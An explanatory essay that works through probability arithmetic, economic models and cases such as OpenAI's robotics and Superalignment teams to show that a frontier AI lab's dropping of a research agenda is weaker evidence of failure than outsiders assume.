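# Why frontier AI labs drop research agendas for reasons other than failure, and how that weakens the evidence of failure

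## Why outsiders read a dropped agenda as a sign of failure

In October 2020 OpenAI stopped its robotics research, a year after it showed a robot hand unscrambling a Rubik's Cube. The public found out the following July, when co-founder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned on a podcast that the company had disbanded the team, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*.

Frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, have far more computing power than most university groups, and they have experimental results that they have not published. So when one of them drops a research agenda, people who follow AI research often conclude that the lab probably found that the approach does not work. This conclusion matters to anyone choosing what to work on or fund, because nobody outside the lab can look at the results directly.

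Some observers immediately read OpenAI's exit from robotics as a sign of failure. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021) quoted the AI researcher Julian Togelius, who wrote that robots are "not a reasonable way to do reinforcement learning", the method of training by trial, error and reward that OpenAI had used. Zaremba gave a more mixed account. He said that a shortage of data had held the robotics work back, and that pretraining (training a model on very large existing datasets) now improved capability far more efficiently. But VentureBeat reported that he also told the podcast he still believed "quite strongly" in the team's approach, and that a company whose mission was robotics would probably have carried on.

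### Terms

A *research agenda* is a sustained line of work built on one approach to a problem, not the team doing it. *Termination* is when a lab ends its own work on an agenda, even if the work continues elsewhere. An agenda is *promising* if it would reach its stated goal when adequately pursued, and *unpromising* otherwise. The same agenda can be promising for one goal but not another. Zaremba thought OpenAI's robotics agenda was promising for building robots but doubted it as a way to build artificial general intelligence, which was OpenAI's goal.

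A *private negative result* is a lab's unpublished finding against an agenda. It is one kind of *evidential cause*, which is a result that ends the work because it bears on whether the agenda is promising. A *non-evidential cause* is anything else that ends the work, such as a reorganisation or the loss of its lead researcher.

When a lab ends an agenda, how much an outsider should update depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that the lab would end the agenda if it were unpromising, divided by the probability that the lab would end it if it were promising. Multiplying the outsider's earlier odds that the agenda is unpromising by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. An outsider who started at even odds and puts the ratio at 4 should move to odds of 4 to 1, or from 50% to 80%.

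Treating a dropped agenda as a failed one assumes that labs are much more likely to drop an unpromising agenda than a promising one. This can be true only if labs seldom drop promising agendas. If labs dropped 40% of their promising agendas, they would be at most 2.5 times as likely to drop an unpromising one, even if they dropped every unpromising agenda.

### A race in which quitting is bad news

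Economists have worked out conditions under which the inference is sound. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, modelled two firms racing towards the same invention, where the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm pays a running cost while it stays in the race, and it can leave at any moment but never return. Neither firm knows how feasible the invention is. Before the race, each receives a private signal about the project's "promise", the part of its feasibility that is common to both firms, and a higher signal justifies more optimism. During the race, a firm observes only whether anyone has won and whether its rival is still racing.

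The secrecy in this set-up is realistic. Moscarini and Squintani cite a 1994 survey of 1,478 research labs in American manufacturing, which found that firms typically protect the profits from an invention through secrecy and a head start.

A firm in the model stays as long as the prize, multiplied by its chance of winning in the next instant, exceeds the cost of staying for that instant. As time passes with no invention, both firms grow more pessimistic, and eventually each would rather leave. A firm that started with a higher signal reaches that point later.

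Suppose firms A and B are both still racing after five years. A does not know B's signal, but it can infer that B would have left by now if the signal were low, say below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. If all values from 4 to 10 are equally likely, A's best guess is 7. Then B leaves. Each signal leads to a different quitting time, so A can infer from the date that B's signal was 4, the lowest value A still thought possible. A's estimate of the project drops at once, although the project has not changed.

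If A was already close to leaving, the drop makes it leave immediately and wish it had left sooner. Moscarini and Squintani call this the "survivor's curse", because A had stayed partly out of a mistaken belief that B was confident. As a result, quite dissimilar firms may leave at nearly the same time when their signals are private, whereas with public signals, firms with different costs would almost always leave at different times. Nearly simultaneous exits by dissimilar firms are therefore some evidence that the firms were acting on private information.

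Exit could hardly be stronger evidence in this race, because once B quits, A knows as much as if B had shown A its signal. In the version of the model that Moscarini and Squintani solve explicitly, A then gives B's signal exactly as much weight as its own when deciding when to quit.

This reasoning assumes that a firm's quitting time depends only on its signal and on things its rival already knows. A firm with an expensive programme gives up sooner than a firm with a cheap one, but each firm knows the other's costs, prize and efficiency, so it can allow for them and infer the other's information about the project. The model leaves out events such as a chief scientist resigning or a parent company merging two divisions. If such events could happen without A knowing, A could not work back from the quitting date to the signal, and the likelihood ratio would fall towards 1. This effect is called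 *dilution*. An outside researcher is in a worse position than A to begin with, because she seldom knows what an agenda costs a lab or what else the lab could do with the money.

Moscarini and Squintani's assumption that a firm cannot return to a line of research it has dropped is also somewhat doubtful. They defend it on the ground that firms seldom return, but OpenAI built a new robotics team in 2024 after disbanding its earlier one, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026). A lab that expects to be able to return needs less bad news before it leaves, so its leaving is weaker evidence of failure.

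If labs published what they found, outsiders would not need to infer failure from a dropped agenda. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, explain why competing firms do not publish their dead ends. In their model, two firms start on a risky line of research that leads either to a valuable discovery or to a dead end, and both can switch to a safer, less valuable line. A firm that hits the dead end switches and tells nobody, because a rival still working on the risky line is not competing for the safe prize. Even a tiny safe prize produces this behaviour. In a numerical example based on pharmaceutical research, with a net return of one dollar on the safe line, the total loss was $19.3 million, or 12% of the value that full cooperation would have produced. In the simulated races, the two firms spent an average of 9.6 and 11.4 months on research that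 the other already knew was a dead end.

This supports the suspicion that a lab which has gone quiet may be holding a private negative result. But in the same model, a firm can also quit without one. The less productive firm gives up the risky line after a fixed time even if it has found nothing wrong, because the longer its rival announces no success, the likelier it is that the rival has found the line to be a dead end and kept quiet. With Akcigit and Liu's numbers, the firm initially gives the risky line a 17% chance of being good, and 36 months of silence lower that to about 6%. The firm left in this way in almost 12% of the simulated races, and some of the lines it left were good. An outsider who had watched the same silence and then took the firm's departure as further bad news would be counting the silence twice.

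Akcigit and Liu also consider a scheme that would pay firms to disclose their dead ends. They assume that a firm's belief does not change when its rival leaves the scheme, and one justification they offer is that a rare, random shock might have forced the rival out. In Moscarini and Squintani's race, no such shock can force a firm out, so leaving reveals everything the quitter knew.

### Team, agenda and field

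An outsider has to establish that a lab stopped an agenda before asking why. Reporters and readers often confuse three events: a company dissolves a team, a lab stops an agenda, and a field abandons it. Economists do too, as when Moscarini and Squintani interpret quitting as the public abandonment of a line of research, "hence dismissing project-specific facilities and research teams".

When OpenAI disbanded its robotics team in 2020, it also ended the research agenda. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reported the team's closure, and the headline was fair because a spokesperson had told VentureBeat that the company had decided "not to pursue further robotics research".

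In November 2026 the same headline would have misled readers. OpenAI had again disbanded its robotics team, and Shao found the company's booth empty at a robotics conference that week. But OpenAI had moved the researchers into its main research group and the hardware staff into its applied division, and its chief executive still aimed to show a humanoid robot in 2027. The company said its researchers had expected at the start of the year to build robotics on video-generating models such as Sora, but had since found that general-purpose models, including its flagship GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly. If so, OpenAI may well have dropped an agenda, in the sense of one approach to robotics, while continuing to work on robotics. But this is the company's own account, given while it was under pressure to cut costs.

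Sometimes even the team's existence is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

A team can also continue after dropping its agenda. In 2025 the Google DeepMind group that studies the inner workings of AI models stepped back from research on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity down into features that people can interpret. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of the group published their reasons. They had tested whether the technique helped to detect users' harmful intent, including in prompts unlike those used for training. A much simpler method, a plain classifier called a linear probe that is trained on the model's internal activity, did this almost perfectly. Classifiers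 built on sparse autoencoders did distinctly worse, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The group left because of evidence and published that reason, so nobody had to infer it from the exit. Its wording was also much milder than "it failed". Smith and colleagues said that their own result would not have been enough without similar findings from other groups, that they did not want everyone to stop, and that they could imagine returning. Other researchers did continue, and the following year Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the technique in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In an artificial setting where they knew the true features in advance, it recovered only 9% of them. In this case, the lab's retreat and the later evidence both count against the technique.

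Sometimes a whole field gives up on an agenda. Moscarini and Squintani mention the massively parallel "fifth generation" computers that separate programmes in Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Community set out to build in the 1980s. All four had dropped the idea by the early 1990s, after the few machines they produced failed commercially. A reorganisation at one company cannot explain why four programmes stopped, so their exits are better evidence of failure than a single lab's. They are still weaker evidence than four independent decisions would be, because the survivor's curse gives each remaining competitor a reason to follow the one that left before it.

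When a single lab really has stopped work on an agenda, it may have found bad results, but there are five other possible causes that are not evidence of failure. A *reorganisation* can split or merge teams and leave nobody with the job of continuing the agenda. The *departure* of a key researcher can end work that depended on that person's knowledge or advocacy. *Compute reallocation* moves chips to products or other research, leaving too few for the agenda's experiments. *Duplication by a rival* removes the reason to continue, because another lab is already doing the same work. *Leaders' preference* ends an agenda when the people who set the lab's direction favour a different approach without having found that the old one cannot work, which is close to how Zaremba described the robotics decision.

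## How other causes of quitting weaken the signal: the arithmetic

Suppose that these five non-evidential causes end promising and unpromising agendas equally often. The size of the dilution then depends on three probabilities.

Let *n* be the probability that something other than evidence against an agenda ends it within some period, say two years. If that doesn't happen, negative results end an unpromising agenda with probability *b* and a promising one with probability *g*. We assume *g* is above zero because experiments can mislead. For example, a software bug or a test on too small a model can make a good approach look bad.

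An unpromising agenda can therefore end in two ways. A non-evidential cause ends it with probability n. With probability 1 − n no such cause strikes, and negative results then end it with probability b. Its total chance of ending is n + (1 − n)b. The same reasoning gives n + (1 − n)g for a promising agenda, so the likelihood ratio is

LR = [n + (1 − n)b] / [n + (1 − n)g]

If b = 0.5 and g = 0.05, negative results alone would end half of the unpromising agendas and one in twenty of the promising ones. These values and the values of n in the table are illustrative, because labs publish no records from which to estimate them. With n = 0.1, the top of the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 and the bottom is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, which gives a ratio of 3.8. The last column shows where an outsider who started at 50% should end up.

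| n | Chance that an unpromising agenda ends | Chance that a promising agenda ends | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a dropped agenda is unpromising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 14.5% | 3.8 | 79% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 33.5% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 52.5% | 1.4 | 59% |

Raising n from 0 to just 0.1 takes the ratio more than two-thirds of the way from 10 down to 1. It barely changes the chance that an unpromising agenda ends, which was already high, but it nearly triples the chance that a promising one does. Promising agendas seldom end because of bad results, so even a small n adds a lot to their chance of ending. An n of 0.05, equal to g, almost halves the ratio, to 5.4.

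Even for a lab with perfect judgement (b = 1, g = 0), the ratio is only 1/n. When n is 0.4, that is 2.5, the same ceiling as before. False matches limit DNA evidence in the same way. If a forensic laboratory wrongly reports a match once in every 1,000 comparisons of samples from different people, a reported match can multiply the odds by at most about 1,000, even if only one person in a billion shares the profile.

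Non-evidential terminations weaken the common argument that a frontier lab's decision deserves special weight because its researchers are so good. If they are good enough to cut g from 0.05 to 0.01, the ratio rises from 10 to 50 in a lab with no such terminations, but only from 3.8 to 5.0 at n = 0.1. An outsider would learn more by finding out how stable the lab is than by finding out how good its researchers are.

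Outsiders will rarely know n. For someone who thinks n is equally likely to be 0 or 0.3, the right method is to average the chances of termination before taking the ratio. This is the same as using n = 0.15, and it gives a ratio of 3.0. Averaging the two ratios themselves, 10 and 1.9, would wrongly give 6. Even a modest suspicion that a lab drops agendas for other reasons therefore removes most of the force of the evidence.

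Researchers who build diagnostic software call the same formula *leaky noisy-OR*. *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (2013) describes it for a finding that any of several causes can produce. A "leak" probability covers all the causes that the model does not list, as n does here. These models can show what *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) calls "explaining-away", in which confirming one possible cause of an effect makes the others less likely. If an outsider learns that a merger of two teams would have ended the agenda whatever its results were, her probability that it failed should return to 50%. If she can establish that nothing of the kind happened, it should rise to 91%. The 79% in the table is an average of these two cases, for someone who does not know which one applies.

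### Working from the share of terminations

That average leads to a second form of the calculation, which needs different information. If there are 2,000 agendas, half of them unpromising, and n = 0.1, non-evidential causes end 100 unpromising and 100 promising agendas. Negative results then end 450 of the 900 remaining unpromising agendas and 45 of the 900 remaining promising ones. In total, 695 agendas end, 495 of them because of negative results.

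The *evidential share*, s, is the fraction of terminations that had an evidential cause, in this case 495 out of 695, or 71%. Among those 495, 91% are unpromising. Among the other 200, exactly half are, just as among the agendas that the labs started with, because the cause took no account of merit. An outsider who sees a termination without its cause should weight the two groups by their size:

P(unpromising | quit) = s × P(unpromising | evidential quit) + (1 − s) × prior

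With these numbers, 0.71 × 91% + 0.29 × 50% = 79%, as before. The evidential share is 39% at n = 0.3 and 22% at n = 0.5.

The share s is much easier to estimate than n. Estimating n requires a list of every agenda a lab had under way, including those that continued, and labs do not publish such lists. For s, a sample of terminations with the reason for each is enough, which is roughly what clinical trial registries contain. A researcher also needs only the probability that an agenda is unpromising given that results ended it, not separate values for b and g.

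The probability rises linearly with s, starting from 50% and gaining about four points for every ten percentage points of s. To reach 75%, an outsider would have to believe that results accounted for about 61% of terminations.

A share counted in one field does not automatically apply to another, because it depends on how many agendas were unpromising to begin with, and results mostly end unpromising ones. With n at 0.1, the evidential share is 79% in a field where four out of five agendas are unpromising but only 56% where one in five is. The formula also assumes that non-evidential causes affect promising and unpromising agendas equally, but some causes that look neutral affect unpromising ones more.

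### The same problem in the stock market

Economists have modelled this kind of dilution in share prices. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) describes a dealer who must quote a price at which he will buy a share (the bid) and a price at which he will sell it (the ask) before he knows who the next customer is. Some customers are insiders who know something about what the share is worth. Others trade for personal reasons, such as losing a job. The dealer cannot tell them apart, and competition keeps his expected profit at zero, so his bid must equal what he will think the share is worth once someone has sold it to him.

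In their worked example, a share is worth either $1 or $11, insiders know which, and everyone else is as likely to buy as to sell. A dealer who starts at even odds values the share at $6. When 10% of traders are insiders, Glosten and Milgrom's equations put his bid at $5.50, so a sale lowers his estimate by 50 cents. When 20% are insiders, the bid is $5, and when half are, it is $3.50. They also prove in general that, other things being equal, a sale moves the price less when fewer of the traders are insiders.

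A sale in this market corresponds to a lab quitting an agenda, and the traders who sell for personal reasons correspond to the non-evidential causes. *Glosten-Milgrom (1985) Notes* (Liu, 2024) writes the bid as a weighted average of the dealer's earlier estimate, which is right if the seller knew nothing, and the value he would infer from an informed seller. The weights are the probabilities of the two kinds of seller, given that a sale occurred. The probability that the seller was informed has the same formula as the evidential share, with an evidential quit in place of an informed sale.

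The dealer has two advantages over an outsider watching AI labs. Glosten and Milgrom assume that he knows how common insiders are, whereas the outsider has to guess n. The dealer also sees a great many trades. In the worked example, halving the share of insiders from 20% to 10% roughly quadruples the number of trades needed for the price to reflect what they know. A busy market can supply the extra trades, but only a handful of labs work at the frontier, and each can end a given agenda only once or twice.

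A later result might seem to undermine the comparison. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (Roşu, 2022) lets the value of the share drift over time instead of staying fixed, and in its model the proportion of insiders has no long-run effect on the gap between bid and ask. When insiders are rare, a given sale probably did not come from one. But the dealer has also learned little from past trades and is very unsure of the value, so if an insider did sell, the share is probably worth much less than the dealer thought. In the long run these two effects cancel exactly.

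That balance takes a long series of trades to develop. Roşu finds that in the short run his market behaves much like Glosten and Milgrom's. An agenda that one or two labs have dropped is a short-run case, so dilution applies in full.

### When a lab carries on

Outsiders pay less attention to the agendas that labs keep, although non-evidential terminations do not weaken that evidence at all. To continue, an agenda has to escape both the non-evidential causes and negative results. Its chance of escaping the non-evidential causes is 1 − n whether it is promising or not, so this factor cancels:

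P(continues | promising) / P(continues | unpromising) = (1 − n)(1 − g) / [(1 − n)(1 − b)] = (1 − g) / (1 − b)

With the same b and g, the likelihood ratio for an agenda that continues is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, whatever n is. Seeing an agenda continue therefore raises an outsider's probability that it is promising from 50% to about 66%. Of the 2,000 agendas above, 855 promising and 450 unpromising ones continue when n is 0.1. When n is 0.5, only 475 and 250 continue, but the ratio is the same.

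A ratio of 1.9 is modest, and a termination is much stronger evidence when n is low. But the termination's ratio falls as n rises, and once n passes about 0.31, an outsider learns more from an agenda that continues than from one that ends. In a lab that reorganises often, the list of surviving projects may therefore be more informative than the list of cancelled ones.

This result assumes that labs have no reasons to continue an agenda apart from the evidence, and they surely have some. A founder may be attached to an agenda, or the company may have promised a product based on it. Suppose half of all agendas are protected in this way and continue whatever happens. All terminations then come from the unprotected half, so the ratio for quitting stays at 3.8 when n is 0.1. The ratio for continuing falls from 1.9 to 1.3, because many unpromising agendas now survive.

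Protectors who can overrule bad results but cannot stop a merger or a resignation do more harm, because they make both continuing and quitting weaker evidence. If half of all agendas have such a protector, the ratio for continuing again falls to 1.3, and the ratio for quitting falls from 3.8 to 2.7. The ratio for quitting falls because fewer agendas end over bad results, while just as many end for other reasons.

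A lab can also continue an agenda because its rivals have not quit. Murto and Välimäki (2010), in *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game*, modelled players who do not know whether their own projects are good. Only good projects produce a success, which is unmistakable and comes at a random time. Each player sees only its own successes, but everyone sees who has quit. Because the players' prospects are linked, each remaining rival gives a player without a success some reason to stay, so players with bad projects stay too long.

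An earlier paper by Murto and Välimäki, *Experimentation and Observational Learning in a Market with Exit*, also found that firms tend to stay in a bad market too long, although almost all of them eventually leave. This delay lowers b over any given period, which weakens the evidence from continuing. Also, if lab A persists mainly because lab B has not quit, an outsider who counts both labs' persistence in the agenda's favour is partly counting B's twice.

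### When several labs quit

When two labs drop the same agenda, an outsider can multiply their ratios only if the labs' reasons for quitting are independent, meaning that among equally promising agendas, one lab's exit doesn't make the other's more likely. At n = 0.1, multiplying gives 3.8 × 3.8, or about 14, and takes the outsider from 50% to 94%.

A shortage of computing power breaks this condition, because labs buy chips and data-centre capacity in the same markets. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reported that the price of a one-year rental contract for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, had risen 60% in a year. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke of "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower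 Is Running Out*. She did not say whether those things included research. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) reported that at about the same time Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described his company as "compute constrained in the near term". If both companies had dropped the same compute-intensive agenda that spring, the shortage could have explained both decisions.

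Suppose an industry-wide squeeze is the only cause of quitting unrelated to results. With probability 0.1 it makes both labs drop the agenda, and otherwise each lab decides on its own results. If the agenda is unpromising, the chance that both quit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.325. If it is promising, the chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.102. The ratio is 3.2, far below 14 and slightly below the 3.8 for one lab quitting when the other's decision is unknown.

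So a second lab quitting can make failure *less* likely. Two labs quit because of results only if both get bad ones, and even for an unpromising agenda the chance of that is half the chance that one lab does. The squeeze is as likely to end two programmes as one, so it becomes the more plausible explanation when both labs leave.

If instead one lab quits and the other carries on, there was no squeeze, so the first lab must have quit because of its results, which gives a ratio of 10. The second lab's persistence is evidence that the agenda is promising, so it divides the ratio by 1.9, leaving 5.3. The table compares this case with one in which each lab faces a separate 10% risk. The percentages are again the probability that the agenda is unpromising, starting from 50%.

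| What the outsider sees | Separate non-evidential causes | One shared squeeze |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs quit | 14.4 (94%) | 3.2 (76%) |
| One quits and the other continues | 2.0 (67%) | 5.3 (84%) |

A squeeze that always hits both labs is an extreme case. If half of each lab's 10% risk comes from a shared squeeze and the rest from its own troubles, two exits give a ratio of about 5.3. The second exit then adds some evidence, but much less than multiplying the two labs' ratios would suggest.

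Labs can also rely on the same negative results. Other groups' findings, for example, helped persuade Smith and colleagues to step back from sparse autoencoders. If a second lab had quit after reading the same papers, its exit would have added little evidence beyond the papers themselves. If two labs respond in the same way to exactly the same results, and nothing else ever ends an agenda, their two exits together have a ratio of 10, the same as one exit. Multiplying the two ratios would wrongly give 100.

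Even labs with separate results may not quit independently, because they watch each other. In Murto and Välimäki's exit game, players gain private information steadily but leave in waves. One player's exit makes the others more pessimistic, so some of them leave at once, which can prompt more exits. The wave stops when nobody else leaves. A player who leaves during a wave reveals that it has had no success so far, but it need not have received a new bad result, since another player's exit may have prompted its own.

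Nearly simultaneous exits are a less reliable clue to private information here than in Moscarini and Squintani's race, because an industry-wide compute shortage would also make dissimilar labs quit at nearly the same time. Pessimism about one approach should end work on that approach and leave unrelated projects alone, while a compute shortage should also end other projects that need many chips, whatever their subject. An outsider who sees two labs leave an agenda in the same month should therefore check what else they cancelled before multiplying the evidence from the two exits together.

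## Compute moved to products and leaders' research preferences

A shortage of computing power can end an agenda that the whole lab still believes in. Suppose a lab assigns each use of its chips a value per unit of compute. A research agenda's value is its chance of success multiplied by what success would be worth to the lab, divided by the compute it needs. If an agenda has a 40% chance of producing something worth 2,000 and needs 100 units of compute, its value is 8 per unit. The lab keeps the agenda as long as other uses of that compute are worth less than 8 per unit.

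At first, the best alternative use of the lab's compute is worth 5 per unit, so the lab keeps the agenda. Then one of its products becomes popular, and using the compute to serve users is worth 12 per unit. The lab drops the agenda, although nobody has run a new experiment and the chance of success is still 40%. An outsider who sees only that the lab dropped the agenda can infer that the lab valued it below 12 per unit, but not whether the value was 11 or 1. She also cannot tell whether the lab doubted that the agenda would succeed or had little use for its success.

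She learns less from a dropped agenda when the alternative is more valuable. Suppose the lab values promising agendas at anywhere from 4 to 20 and unpromising ones at anywhere from 0 to 16, with every value in each range equally likely. When the alternative is worth 5, the lab drops 5 in 16 unpromising agendas and 1 in 16 promising ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. When the alternative is worth 12, the lab drops 12 in 16 unpromising agendas and 8 in 16 promising ones, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

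The outsider may also know that the lab kept the agenda when the alternative was worth 5. The agenda's value then lies between 5 and 12. With these ranges, 7 in 16 agendas of either kind have such a value, so the ratio is exactly 1. Other ranges would give other numbers, but if a lab kept an agenda through the quiet years and dropped it in a boom, its end is generally weaker evidence of failure than the exit alone suggests.

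Labs can apply this test often. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. If each review had a 2% chance of ending an agenda whatever its merits, the chance that at least one of eight reviews over two years would do so, n, would be about 0.15. That would lower the earlier likelihood ratio from 10 to 3.0.

### How labs divide their compute

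The most detailed public estimates of how labs use their compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI companies' chips and spending. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute under research and development (R&D), which includes training new models, and the other half under inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI has also estimated OpenAI's spending for 2024 and done the same for three other developers.

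| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | no dollar figure | no dollar figure | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

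The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their share-listing documents. The other figures are less certain. OpenAI's 2024 figures come from documents it showed investors before the year ended, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative".

The share of OpenAI's compute that went to research fell from about three-quarters to half in a year, but the amount did not fall. Epoch AI estimates that the company's total capacity grew during 2025 from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million, which would mean that research compute roughly tripled. These figures do not support the claim that research as a whole lost compute to products.

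A single agenda can still lose its compute while the lab's research total triples. R&D includes training the next flagship model and running the experiments that prepare for it, and these can absorb all the growth. Fortune (2026) reported that the established labs often complain of being "compute constrained", meaning they lack the capacity for open-ended research with no product in view. So an outsider should ask how close an agenda was to the lab's main models, as well as how much the lab was spending on research.

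### The Superalignment team

Reporters have documented one agenda's shortage of compute in unusual detail. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI wanted the core technical problems solved within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

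The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the remaining work. To train it, they would study *scalable oversight*, in which AI models help people judge work that people could not judge alone. They would also study how a model generalises from tasks people can supervise to tasks people cannot. To check the result, they would use *automated interpretability*, in which software searches for problems inside the model. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

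OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But the promise was ambiguous, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year with most arriving at the end. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem rather than to the team, which it called its "chief basic research bet", and it expected many other teams to contribute.

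The words "secured to date" also mattered because OpenAI's compute was growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. A fifth of that would have been about 5% of OpenAI's capacity a year later and little more than 1% by the end of 2025. The pledge was larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. But on some readings, OpenAI could have kept the pledge while giving the work a small and shrinking share of its chips.

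About six anonymous sources told Kahn that the team never got anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. They said leaders also routinely refused its requests for "flex" compute, the extra compute researchers could ask for between quarterly reviews. One said the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a brief summary of a New Yorker investigation, gives the team's share as 1–2%, which fits Kahn's account but is second-hand.

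OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. His sources had good reason to stay anonymous, since they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI's exit agreements barred former staff from criticising it. But people close to a team that has just closed may prefer to blame its budget rather than its ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the refusals began. Five said they increased after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the refusals had gone on from the start. Neither account is evidence of a private negative result. Refusals from the start would have come before the team had much time to produce results, and the boardroom fight is the more obvious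 explanation for a later increase.

The public statements do not mention bad results either. *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Metz, 2024) reported on 14 May 2024 that Sutskever was leaving. Three days later Leike explained that he had resigned after long disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

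According to Kahn's summary, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that they would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. That is a preference about how to do safety research, and they cited no finding against the team's methods.

OpenAI dissolved the team that week, reassigned the roughly 25 remaining people and said it would fold the work into its wider research. The team had published experiments in December 2023 on *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. At the end of May, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic, a rival lab, where his new team would also study weak-to-strong generalisation, along with scalable oversight.

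OpenAI published two related papers in June 2024. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al.) trained models to point out errors in code, a form of scalable oversight. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao et al.) applied to GPT-4 the interpretability technique that Google DeepMind's group later reduced its work on. Leike co-wrote both, so they are evidence that the research had been producing results, but not that OpenAI kept up the effort after he left.

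Leike knew the team's unpublished results as well as anyone, and he chose to continue with the same methods elsewhere. Researchers get attached to their own ideas, but his choice is still some evidence that the methods had not failed, while the team's closure is hardly any evidence of failure.

### ChatGPT, Sora and the "side quests"

In late 2025, ChatGPT competed with experimental research for OpenAI's chips. Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's model on independent tests, and in December Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a report from the Financial Times, cites 10 current and former employees who said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT.

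Researchers at OpenAI had to apply to top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that those who did not work on LLMs were often refused or given too little compute to validate their research. One person said that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year, but did not name them.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account on the record. He said that "long-term, foundational research" still took up the majority of the company's compute and investment, and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. If he meant all of OpenAI's compute, this is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that inference used about half of it in 2025, because the rest had to cover training new product models as well as long-term research. He may have been counting that training as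 foundational research, or speaking only of the research budget. Either way, his statement could be true even if OpenAI turned down requests from people working on other things.

Giving an agenda too little compute for a proper test also weakens the evidence, because a good approach may fail and the lab may count that failure against it. In the earlier arithmetic, this raises g, the probability that negative results end a promising agenda. If g rises from 0.05 to 0.25 while b stays at 0.5, the likelihood ratio for an agenda that ended because of its results falls from 10 to 2. With n at 0.1, the overall ratio is 1.7. An outsider who hears that an agenda "didn't work" should therefore ask how large the experiments were.

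In March 2026 OpenAI told its staff that it was cutting lower-priority work. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," said Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Quartz summarised. She told employees that Altman and Chen were deciding which work had lower priority. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), citing CNBC, reported that the company was pausing all side quests to focus on coding and business users.

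The following week OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of compute and that downloads had dropped 45% by January. The app was also unprofitable, and it exposed OpenAI to complaints about deepfakes and copyright shortly before a possible stock market listing. OpenAI gave up a deal in which Disney would invest $1 billion and license more than 200 characters. Before the closure, people familiar with the video team had told the Financial Times that the team felt under-resourced because its work was less relevant to ChatGPT.

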